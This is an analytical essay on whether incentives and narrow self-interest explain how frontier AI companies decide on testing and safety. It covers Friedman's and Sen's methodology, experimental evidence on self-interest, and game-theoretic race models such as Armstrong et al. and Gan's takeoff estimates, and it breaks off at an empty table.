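# Incentives and self-interest as explanations of how AI developers behave on safety

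## What does it mean to explain an AI company's conduct by its incentives?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence decide how long to test a model before release, how much to spend on safety research and which laws to support. People who want to predict those decisions often ask what the company stands to gain or lose. An incentive is a gain or loss that an actor can expect from a choice. Explaining conduct by incentives means tracing it to those expected gains and losses, whatever values the actor professes. Economists have reasoned about firms this way since the nineteenth century. The method is contested for AI companies because several of them say they exist to serve a purpose beyond profit, and some of their founders warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe.

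A frontier AI company builds models at or near the highest level of capability. There are perhaps a dozen. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. China has Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu. *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, counted five major Chinese releases in about a month early in 2026, with many of the capabilities of the American models at a fraction of the price. The governments of the United States and China have the most influence over these companies, followed by the European Union and Britain. These governments both regulate the companies and buy from them, and they have incentives of their own.

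### A delay for more testing

Suppose a company has finished training a new model, and its safety team asks for three more months of testing before release. The decision affects at least five groups.

| | What the delay brings them | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| The company | A lower chance of a lawsuit, scandal or ban; a name for care | Three months of sales, and perhaps the lead |
| Its investors | Less risk of a sudden collapse in value | Later returns, and a lower valuation if a rival releases first |
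| Its staff | Less chance of having built something harmful | Some of the value of their shares; the standing that comes with being first |
| Its rivals | Time to catch up and win customers | Pressure to test for longer themselves, if buyers come to expect it |
| The public | Less chance of harm | Three months without whatever good the model would do |

AI companies have very large financial incentives to move quickly. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that Goldman Sachs expected the industry to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Companies have to earn that money back while keeping customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mills noted that they also have a reason to be cautious,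 because they could face civil or criminal liability for an unsafe product. Employees' views do not fit neatly with either incentive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since returned to give talks to current employees, described people there asking one another, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

Delay is also a different kind of sacrifice from funding research. A company can give its safety team a twentieth of its computing power and barely slow down, since much of the work of building models runs in parallel. A three-month delay is harder to make up. So a company that funds safety research generously may still refuse when its safety team asks for more time, and its budget is a poor guide to how it will respond.

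### Whose costs count

Much of the harm that extra testing might prevent would fall on people outside the company. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the choice. The following example uses invented figures to show how much this can matter.

Say that a serious failure would do $10 billion of damage, and that the three months of testing would cut its probability from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected harm avoided, *E*, is then $200 million. Say that the company itself would bear a share *s* of one tenth, through lawsuits and lost business. The delay costs the company *C*. If the company counts only its own losses, it waits when

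*sE* > *C*,

that is, when the delay costs less than $20 million. If it also gives some weight *w* to losses that fall on others, it waits when

(*s* + *w*(1 − *s*))*E* > *C*.

With *w* equal to 1, so that a stranger's loss counts for as much as its own, the company will pay up to $200 million to wait. With *w* at a quarter it will pay up to $65 million. (The sum leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which a fuller version would have to include.)

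Narrow self-interest is concern only for one's own money, power, status and survival, so *w* is zero in the formula. Broad self-interest is whatever the actor wants, including the good of others, so *w* can take any value. Mission commitment is an aim, such as safe AI for humanity, that an actor says it will serve even when doing so leaves it worse off. A company that states such a commitment claims that its *w* is well above zero, which may or may not be true.

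### Three claims of different strength

People who say that incentives drive AI companies may mean any of three things. They may mean only that incentives influence conduct, so that fewer companies will choose a delay if it becomes more expensive. Hardly anyone disputes this. They may mean that incentives predict conduct better than stated values do, which could be useful to know even if it held in only seven cases out of ten. Or they may mean that companies always choose power or profit over their values when the two conflict, a universal claim that one clear exception would refute.

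People often treat evidence that incentives influence a company as evidence that its values always give way to them. If a company cuts its testing from eight weeks to five after a rival announces a launch, incentives have plainly influenced it. But the remaining five weeks also need explaining, and someone who thinks values always give way has to show that those weeks served the company's own interest too.

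Some critics who claim that an AI company's values always give way grant that many employees care deeply about safety, and that the leaders may as well. They also grant that safety teams, internal policies and public promises shape what a company does from day to day, sometimes in ways that make no sense as profit-seeking. But they predict that when any of these seriously conflicts with the company's power or its ability to build stronger models, the company will bend or drop it. Employees will then come to describe their own work in a way that makes the change look responsible, and those who cannot accept the new account will leave. None of this requires anyone to think cynically. On this view, an observer can predict the company's conduct about correctly by treating it as if it sought power and kept its safety practices only when they didn't get in the way.

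*Egoism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a milder relative of this position, Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism". On this view, people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the beneficiaries are friends, family or favourite causes. Kavka's version allows exceptions, so a single act of sacrifice does not refute it, but the critics' version allows fewer.

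The claim also has two weaknesses. First, someone has to say beforehand what counts as "serious". Otherwise a critic can conclude that whatever a company gave up for safety must have been minor, and no sacrifice could ever count against the claim. Second, "power" is not a single quantity. A government contract gives a company one kind of power and the trust of researchers gives it another, and there may be no fact about which is greater. When two options look about equally good for gaining power, the values of the people in charge can decide between them without any loss of power. Power-seeking would then be real but would leave part of the company's conduct unexplained.

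### Judging a theory by its predictions

The phrase "as if" has a long history in economics. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience, so its assumptions need not describe anyone's actual psychology. He was answering the old complaint that economics takes man to be "selfish and money-grubbing", and he gave examples. Leaves grow around a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get. Leaves don't deliberate, but the hypothesis correctly implies that foliage is thicker on the south side than on the north, and that the difference is smaller where something shades the south. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the angles with the proper formulas, though he may say he "just figures it out". Friedman held that firms likewise behave, under a wide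 range of circumstances, as if they were maximising their expected returns.

On Friedman's view, a chief executive's sincere devotion to safety does not refute an explanation of an AI company's conduct by its incentives, just as a billiard player's ignorance of geometry does not refute the formulas that predict his shots. Claiming that the devotion is fake does not support the explanation either. Friedman would ignore the executive's psychology and check which forecasts came true.

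Friedman expected the profit hypothesis to predict firms' behavior well because, even if habit or chance actually drives their decisions, firms that happen to act profitably grow. The rest lose resources and survive only if someone outside supplies more. Critics of AI companies make the same argument when they say that a company that will not chase power soon stops being a frontier company. But AI companies can draw on money from outside their AI business. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown on investors' capital, while Google and Meta can pay for AI out of older, very profitable businesses. The industry also has few firms and is so young that this kind of selection has had little time to work. So far, selection has depended more on what investors believe about the future than on what customers pay. It probably affects these companies less evenly than it would a trade with thousands of small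 firms and thin margins.

Friedman was more careful about the argument's limits than its popular version suggests. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum gives nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but a wildly wrong one for a feather. For Friedman, a statement of where the formula works is part of the hypothesis. He also required predictions to be "not truistic", meaning that they could turn out to be false, and counted a hypothesis as rejected when its predictions fail more often than those of an alternative. Testing the hypothesis that AI companies follow their incentives therefore requires comparing its predictions with those of an alternative, and the obvious alternative is that companies do what their stated missions require.

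### When self-interest explains everything

Appeals to self-interest most often break the requirement that predictions be capable of failing. In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) pointed out that a person's interests can be defined so that every choice furthers them. If you take *x* when you could have had *y*, an economist can infer that you prefer *x*, assign *x* the higher utility, and conclude that you maximised your utility. So long as your choices are consistent, this holds whether you are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Sen called this definitional egoism. In the testing example, it would mean choosing *w* after seeing what the company did. If the company waited, we would infer that it wanted to protect the public and count waiting as getting what it wanted.

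As Sen acknowledged, the theory is not quite empty, because inconsistent choices would contradict it. But tastes change, and an observer can seldom tell a change of taste from an inconsistency. If a company promises long testing one year and abandons it the next, it may have acted inconsistently, or it may now want something else.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others with one who pushes a comrade onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want, so such a broad definition counts them as equally self-interested and misses the difference people care about.

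Sen's argument does not require people to be selfless. Sen placed the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes, along with ideas such as business ethics, between the claims of oneself and the claims of everyone. An engineer may stay late out of loyalty to a team rather than greed or love of humanity. Sen also separated sympathy from commitment. Someone who acts from sympathy feels better when others do well, while someone who acts from commitment chooses what they believe will leave them worse off than an available alternative. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, observes that sympathy is less troublesome for orthodox theory, since concern for others can enter a person's own welfare like any other taste. Commitment is harder to fit into the theory, and an AI company claims to act from it when it says that its mission comes before its returns.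 Sen's question was whether to accept "the invariable pursuit of self-interest in each act", which can be tested against particular acts.

### What a useful prediction looks like

Friedman's standard and Sen's objection together give a test with three conditions. First, the forecaster must make the prediction before knowing the outcome. Friedman allowed such predictions about past events, so old records can be used to check them. Second, the prediction must rest on narrow self-interest, defined in advance as the company's money, power, status and survival. Third, it must differ from what one would predict of a mission-led company in the same position.

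People neglect the last condition most. In the example of the three months of testing, if the delay costs $15 million, a company that cares only for itself will wait, because it expects to save $20 million. A company with a strong mission will wait too, so an observer can't tell from the delay which kind of company it is. If the delay costs $300 million, both kinds will release the model immediately. They act differently only at costs in between, such as $100 million. Even then, a release does not show that the company cares for nobody else, since a company with *w* at a quarter would also have released. It shows that the company's concern for others, if it has any, was too weak to make it accept that cost.

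Genuine safety work often costs a company little. Alignment research, for example, aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, which also makes them easier to sell. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn chatbots into products. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of the field, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities, and that this made the distinction between alignment and capabilities research mostly meaningless. If that is even partly right, an observer cannot infer from a company's spending on alignment research whether the company wanted safety or sales.

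The same caution applies to conduct that looks reckless. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals may release early because it thinks the public is better off with it in front, so a sincere mission and plain ambition can lead to the same launch date. The company may also hold that belief because it is convenient, and the launch alone does not show whether it does.

A dispute in early 2026 came close to meeting the conditions. The US Department of Defense had given Anthropic until 27 February to accept its demands about the use of the company's AI. Before the outcome was known, a proponent of the claim that values always give way predicted that Anthropic would give in at once, give in under legal compulsion, appear to win and then yield quietly over the following months, or refuse and go under. The proponent added that it would count against the claim if Anthropic lost the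 partnership at great cost and remained a frontier company. Anthropic did not accept the demands. RANE reported in *Trump Administration's Anthropic Ban Puts U.S. AI Lead at Risk* (2026) that President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, giving some of them six months to do so, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

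The forecast was a good one because it could have proved wrong, though one of its branches was weak because outsiders can't tell a company that yields in secret from one that holds firm. A more cynical reading, which may be right, is that Anthropic refused in order to guard its own power, since a company that submits once invites the state to dictate terms from then on. But this counts as an explanation by narrow self-interest only if its proponents said beforehand that Anthropic valued its independence more than the government's business. Otherwise they could have explained a surrender just as easily, by saying that the company was protecting its contracts.

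## How well does self-interest predict what people do?

Predicting an AI company's conduct from its narrow self-interest assumes that people generally act in their narrow self-interest. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested that assumption for decades, mostly on individuals and often with small sums of money. Some measured how often people follow self-interest when it conflicts with other motives. Others measured how well people judge one another's motives, which matters here because nearly everyone who predicts what AI companies will do is an outsider.

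### Giving blood for nothing, or for $15

In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner compared how much personal gain affected people's choices with how much others expected it to. In one study, they asked students whether they would give blood for free, whether they would for $15, and what share of other students would agree. *Startling differences between humans and jukeboxes*, an essay on the blog Experimental History, gives the results.

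| | For nothing | For $15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who said they would give blood | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
| Students' guess about their peers | 32% | 62% | 30 points |

The students expected money to matter three times as much as it did in their own answers, where the difference between the paid and unpaid offers was not statistically significant. They mainly underestimated how many of their peers would help for free. That guess was 31 points too low, while their guess for a $15 payment was 11 points too low.

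That study used a small sample of undergraduates. Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated it with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, registering their plans in advance. Both groups overestimated the effect of payment by a little under 0.6 standard deviations. In a second study, participants overestimated the difference between smokers' and non-smokers' views on smoking policy by 0.75 standard deviations in one sample and 0.84 in the other.

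All these comparisons share a weakness. The researchers checked people's guesses about others against what those others said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. Only about 3 per cent of people donate blood, so many of the 63 per cent who said they would probably overstated their willingness. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski 2022) contrasts Miller and Ratner's work with experiments by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, who compared predictions with behaviour. In one experiment, 83 per cent of students said they would buy a daffodil at a coming charity sale, and they expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one, but only 43 per cent did. The students overestimated themselves by 40 points and their peers by 13, which suggests that people who expect others to be self-interested judge them fairly well and are wrong mainly about themselves.

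Epley and Dunning suggested that both results could be right, because people judge the influence of self-interest accurately when its rewards are immediate and overestimate it when the rewards are remote. Epley's later work also supports Miller and Ratner in some settings. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, studied 2,118 people in the United States through scenarios, memories and live interactions. Those who needed help consistently underestimated how willing others were to give it. But favours asked face to face are usually small, and refusing them is embarrassing, so this is weak evidence about large sacrifices.

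Experiments with real donors have not settled how much payment matters. Goette and Stutzer found in a field experiment that lottery tickets increased blood donations, particularly among less motivated donors, while a free cholesterol test had no discernible effect. In a small experiment described in Big Think's *The psychology of the no-makeup selfie*, an offer of about $7 reduced the share of people willing to give from 43 to 33 per cent. This may be a case of crowding out, in which a payment weakens a moral motive. Even a strong response to a reward is not enough to show that people acted for the sake of it. Bruers, Ooghe and Schokkaert (2025), in *Small Quasi-Cash Rewards*, found that a small extra coupon had a strong effect on plasma donors, but their survey suggested that donors may have wanted to return the favour, or may have taken the coupon as a sign that plasma was badly needed.

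### Why people describe themselves as selfish

*The norm of self-interest* (Miller, 2001; first published in 1999) proposes that Western cultures have a norm that self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful influence on behaviour, and that people who live under this norm act and speak as though they care more about their material interests than they do.

According to Ylikoski, the norm works partly through suspicion. A person who admits to a selfish motive seems honest, since nobody gains by inventing one, while a person who claims an unselfish motive may be hiding something. So it is easier to say that you volunteer because it's fun or looks good on a CV than because you want to help. Ylikoski's example is charities, which raise more when they offer donors candles or other small goods in return. Miller and two colleagues argued that the donors don't want the candles, and that the purchase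 gives them an ordinary-looking reason to act on compassion. Other experimenters confirmed the pattern but explained it differently. One team got very similar results just by suggesting how much to give, so people may be using the candle's price to judge what a normal donation is. Miller's theory of the norm has weaker support than his and Ratner's finding about blood donation.

People may also sincerely mistake a moral act for a profitable one. *The Illusion of Morality as Self-Interest* reports three questionnaire studies in which people often said that cooperating on problems such as overfishing and pollution would serve their own long-run interest, although it typically does not when each person is one among millions.

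If Miller is right, observers should not trust admissions of self-interest more than professions of ideals. An AI executive who tells investors that safety is good for business may be describing the real motive or giving the reason that investors find respectable. The same executive has an incentive to talk about the mission when recruiting researchers. Observers can learn little from either statement until they compare it with what the company did.

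Outsiders also get lopsided evidence about whom to trust. In a trust game, one player hands money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. Ylikoski reports that typically 80 to 90 per cent of second players honour the trust, while first players expect only 45 to 60 per cent to do so. One explanation is that people find out when they trust someone who cheats them, but not when they refuse to trust someone who would have been honest. Contracts with penalties have a similar effect, because when a partner behaves well, people credit the penalties and keep their low opinion of the partner. Observers of AI companies may make both errors, since a broken promise makes news and a launch that a company quietly put off may not. Companies like to publicise their restraint, though, so good behaviour probably goes unseen less often than in a trust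 game.

### Do people want the policies that pay them?

Researchers have used large representative surveys to study self-interest in politics. In their review of this work, *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991), David Sears and Carolyn Funk counted as self-interest only fairly near-term effects on the material welfare of a person and their immediate family. On this definition, personal stakes usually predicted opinions weakly, and party, ideology and feelings about social groups predicted them much better. There were exceptions where the stakes were large and obvious, such as homeowners' support for cutting property taxes. By 2008, a team of leading political scientists described it as the scholarly consensus that self-interest was not a major influence on opinions or votes.

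Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self‐Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, replied that some scholars had found self-interest to have little effect on political attitudes largely because of how they defined it. In their view, these scholars had narrowed the meaning of self-interest, declared ordinary demographic differences impossible to interpret, and assumed that a group's interests were separate from those of its members. In an essay for ProSocial World, Weeden and Kurzban also disputed the claim that unemployed people do not rally behind policies to relieve economic distress. In a large American survey, roughly three quarters of the unemployed thought the government should provide a decent standard of living for people without work, compared with less than half of full-time workers. Over half of the unemployed wanted more spending on unemployment benefits, compared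 with about a quarter of full-time workers.

Those differences are large, but self-interest can still be a weak predictor overall. Suppose that one person in twenty is unemployed and that support for the policy is 75 per cent among the unemployed and 45 per cent among everyone else. The correlation between being unemployed and supporting the policy is then only about 0.13, and employment status accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in opinion. Having a stake raises support by 30 points among the few people who have one, but it explains little of the variation across the whole public. Some of the disagreement over whether self-interest is "major" comes from treating the size of the gap and the share of variation explained as competing measurements.

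The dispute is also about method. The economist Bryan Caplan, who defends the older view, objected that the studies supporting that view report the effect of self-interest after controlling for other factors. In *Rejoinder to Weeden*, he said it would count against him if Weeden and Kurzban added standard controls such as ideology to their regressions and showed that the controls had small effects and that the effects of self-interest shrank by less than 25 per cent. Whether this test is fair depends on what causes what. If losing a job turns people to the left, and they then favour higher benefits, controlling for ideology hides part of the effect of losing the job. If people on the left are more likely to be out of work for some unrelated reason, leaving ideology out makes self-interest look stronger than it is. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by following the same people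 before and after they lose their jobs.

The rest of the disagreement is about what to call self-interest, so no survey could settle it. In the usual terminology, a member of a religious minority who opposes discrimination against that minority is acting on group interest. Weeden and Kurzban see no reason to treat this differently from an unemployed person's support for unemployment benefits, which also helps many strangers in the same position. They would also include a worker who backs unemployment insurance because they expect to lose their job later, and a young person who wants abortion to stay legal so they can put off having children. They call this category "inclusive interests". It is broader than Sears and Funk's but avoids the emptiness that Sen complained of, because Weeden and Kurzban infer people's interests from income, religion, sexual history and similar facts before looking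 at their opinions. Their predictions can therefore be wrong, and Weeden and Kurzban accept that on some issues they are.

Forecasters of AI companies must also choose how broadly to define self-interest. A definition limited to the next year's revenue will miss much self-interested behaviour, including a company's efforts to protect its independence or shape future rules. A wider definition will capture more of this behaviour, as long as the forecaster works out each company's interests from facts such as who funds it and who buys from it.

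### Games for real money

Economists can avoid the trouble with surveys by paying people according to what they choose. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept a penny, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer only a penny. Experiments in over 20 countries, according to the magazine America, found that most people offer much more, usually 40 to 50 per cent, and that second players reject offers below 20 per cent about half the time. Rejecting an offer costs the second player money, so narrow self-interest can't easily explain it. A generous offer may still be selfish, because the first player has reason to fear rejection.

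The dictator game removes that fear by giving the second player no say. Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred papers in *Dictator Games* (2011) and found that people gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing, as self-interest predicts, and about 17 per cent split the money equally. It is unclear how much of this giving is kindness. John List found in 2007 that far fewer people gave anything once they could also take money from the other player, which suggests that many give because the set-up makes giving the expected thing to do.

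Generosity also depends on who benefits. In *Selfishness examined*, Caporael, Dawes and colleagues (1989) had people choose once, anonymously, whether to contribute money towards a bonus for their group. When members could talk beforehand, they contributed at high rates despite having no selfish incentive. The researchers linked this to people's bias towards their own group. An employee's loyalty to colleagues could work the same way, and it may help the company more than the public.

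Self-interest predicts behavior much better in competitive markets than in bargaining. Alvin Roth and colleagues tested both in four cities for *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (1991). Pairs of players bargaining over a sum made the usual generous offers. But when nine buyers bid for a single object that was worth the same to each, the price rose within a few rounds until the seller took nearly all the gain.

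The buyers were not necessarily greedier than the bargainers. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt pointed out that a buyer who dislikes unequal outcomes cannot prevent them in such a market, because if that buyer bids low, someone else wins and the seller still takes nearly everything. Strong competition can therefore make people with different values all behave as if they were selfish. Frontier AI companies are under some of this pressure, but their products differ, and a company that delays a release at least prevents any harm its own model would have done in the meantime.

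### From individuals to companies

Companies probably behave more selfishly than the people in these experiments, partly because they can replace employees who get in the way. *Startling differences between humans and jukeboxes* gives the example of Wells Fargo, a bank that set its staff impossible sales targets. Employees met them by opening fake accounts in customers' names, and the bank fired those who refused or complained. The original staff may have been as honest as anyone else, but the people who kept their jobs were the ones who would go along with it. Groups also seem to choose more selfishly even when nobody loses a job. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed the experiments in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012) and found that teams generally come closer to the selfish prediction than people deciding alone.

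If Epley and Dunning are right that self-interest is strongest when its rewards are immediate, good intentions are less likely to prevail when a company is deciding whether to delay a model. The company loses sales at once, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and may be years away. Outside money can weaken the selection that Friedman described, but a firm that keeps accepting such losses may still fall behind.

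None of this shows that companies are purely selfish. Economics students often behave more selfishly than other students, though researchers cannot tell whether the training changes them or selfish people choose the subject. Yet, as Ylikoski notes, even economics students do not behave as the theory of rational choice predicts. Selection or training can make a group more selfish and still leave it far from purely selfish. A company also differs from a random sample of people because a few individuals hold most of the power. A founder with firm control and unusual values could make a company more or less selfish than its average employee.

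To settle whether companies are more selfish than their members, researchers would have to compare the two on the same decisions. Before each decision, they would need to estimate what a safer choice would cost the company and how much harm it would prevent. They would also need to ask employees in private what they would choose, ideally with some of their own money at stake. If a company kept releasing models when most of its staff would have waited, the organisation would be influencing decisions in a way that surveys of individuals miss. Researchers could look for the source of that influence by following people from before they joined until after they left, and by comparing companies that must keep raising money with those that don't.

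The sample would have to include companies that have dropped out of the frontier. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether careful companies fail because they are careful. There are so few frontier companies that most of the evidence would have to come from many decisions at each one. Because the same few leaders make those decisions, researchers would learn much less from a hundred decisions than from a hundred separate companies.

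## Why would a company that fears a catastrophe still race?

Some founders of frontier AI companies warn that the technology could cause a catastrophe, yet keep building it as fast as they can. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation that doesn't assume the warnings are insincere. A company may fear a catastrophe and still expect that if it slowed down alone, it would lose the lead and make the world hardly any safer. If its rivals reason the same way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts back on safety because the others might.

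The main tool for explaining this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to test a new model for three months or release it now. Both would prefer that both test. But if one releases while the other tests, the one that releases wins most of the customers. Each therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both releasing is the Nash equilibrium, because neither company can do better by switching to testing alone, although both would gain if they could switch together.

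An equilibrium is a prediction about where choices will settle, and that outcome can be bad for everyone. Some games have several equilibria, and in those games incentives alone do not determine what the players do.

### How much safety can the leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied this idea to AI. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

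A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team can see every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a lead of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by taking fewer precautions, enough to make up the lead. Its own safety has to be just below *s* − Δ. Since its AI would then work with about that probability, undercutting the leader is worth at most

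*s* − Δ.

If the runner-up lets the leader win, the AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*. Holding back is therefore worth

*s*(1 − *e*).

The runner-up holds back as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ. Subtracting *s* from both sides and changing signs gives *se* ≤ Δ, or

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, reasoning that at this level the runner-up's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

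If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The runner-up holds back because that gets it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, while undercutting would get it just under 0.2. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the runner-up would undercut, because that would get it almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 for holding back. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

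(The formula gives the safest outcome that can last. When enmity is below 1, riskier ones can last too. A runner-up that is going to lose anyway pays nothing for being more reckless, and the leader has to follow it down to stay in front. In the first example, any safety level from 0.2 to 0.4 is an equilibrium for the leader.)

Neither team in these examples wants a disaster. The leader accepts a 60 per cent chance of one because the runner-up is close behind with a safety level of about 0.2. If the leader alone switched to full precautions, the runner-up would win, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80 per cent. The *e* in the formula is the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up's temptation to take risks to win limits how careful the leader can be. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but a leader with no enmity, which cared only about avoiding disaster, would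 make the same choice.

Enmity need not be selfish either. A company may mind losing because it wants the money or because it sincerely believes its rival would misuse the technology, and the formula does not distinguish between these motives.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

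| | Teams know nobody's capability, including their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand in the race. A team without that information can't tell whether a small cut in precautions would change who wins. Usually it wouldn't, but the team bears the extra risk every time it wins. Once teams know where they stand, they can see when a cut would decide the race.

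Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends partly on the enmity between teams. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones feel fairly secure, so a reckless team wins only if all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if another strong team is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer when enmity is low, as in the second row, because a leader then takes full precautions with only a moderate lead. With full enmity, private knowledge is at least as safe, and it is safer when capability counts for more than risk-taking.

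Having more teams usually increases the chance of disaster. With public knowledge and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 per cent, because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink.

The result about information depends on each team choosing its safety level once. A team that discovers a rival close behind can cut its precautions, but it cannot offer to slow down if the rival does too, or threaten to speed up if the rival doesn't. Companies that release several models a year can make such offers and threats.

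### The price of a month's delay

The quantities in that model have no units, so it cannot show how many months a race saves or how much danger it adds. Gan (2026) tries to estimate both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three AI companies, or "labs", go through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

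In the model, slowing down has two opposite effects on the danger. It gives safety research more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, and a year of that research cuts the danger at every later level by nearly two thirds. But the lab also spends more months at each level, exposed to the remaining danger. If safety research did nothing to reduce the danger, delay would only add exposure, and neither a racing lab nor a regulator would want it. The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on how productive safety research is.

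Two forces make a lab go faster than the labs would choose together. One is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. The other is the contest for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 per cent of the time instead of a third.

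Gan combines these forces into a "hurdle", the smallest reduction in danger for which a lab will accept one more month of delay. The calculation for a racing lab goes as follows. A month's delay costs the lab 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize fall. The total is 2.75 per cent. Since the lab counts only a third of the harm that its speed does to the industry, the month must remove three times as much danger before the lab thinks it worthwhile, or about 8.3 per cent. In symbols the hurdle is

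*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the strength of the link between arriving early and winning, and *π* the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. (The percentages measure cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.)

If a common rule slows all the labs equally, the delay does not affect who wins, and the decision takes all the losses into account. The hurdle is then only *r*, or 0.25 per cent. A racing lab requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the three labs would if they decided together.

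| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
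| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the gap. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the harm also gives three times the weight to any private advantage, including the prize.

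A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. Suppose it cuts its research to the 0.06 per cent that the rule would require. Each lab contributes a third of the total hazard, so if its rivals changed nothing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 61 per cent. The rivals also slow, from 50 to 35 per cent, because the contest is less close, but they are still racing each other. The chance of catastrophe therefore falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. Even a lab that cares only about safety may reasonably doubt that this was worth giving up its lead.

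Requiring more safety research also helps much less without a limit on speed. When every lab has to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, racing labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. With the same safety requirement and a common limit on speed, it would be 4 per cent. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race.

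### What Gan assumed

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs to the model. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls the baseline illustrative.

| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
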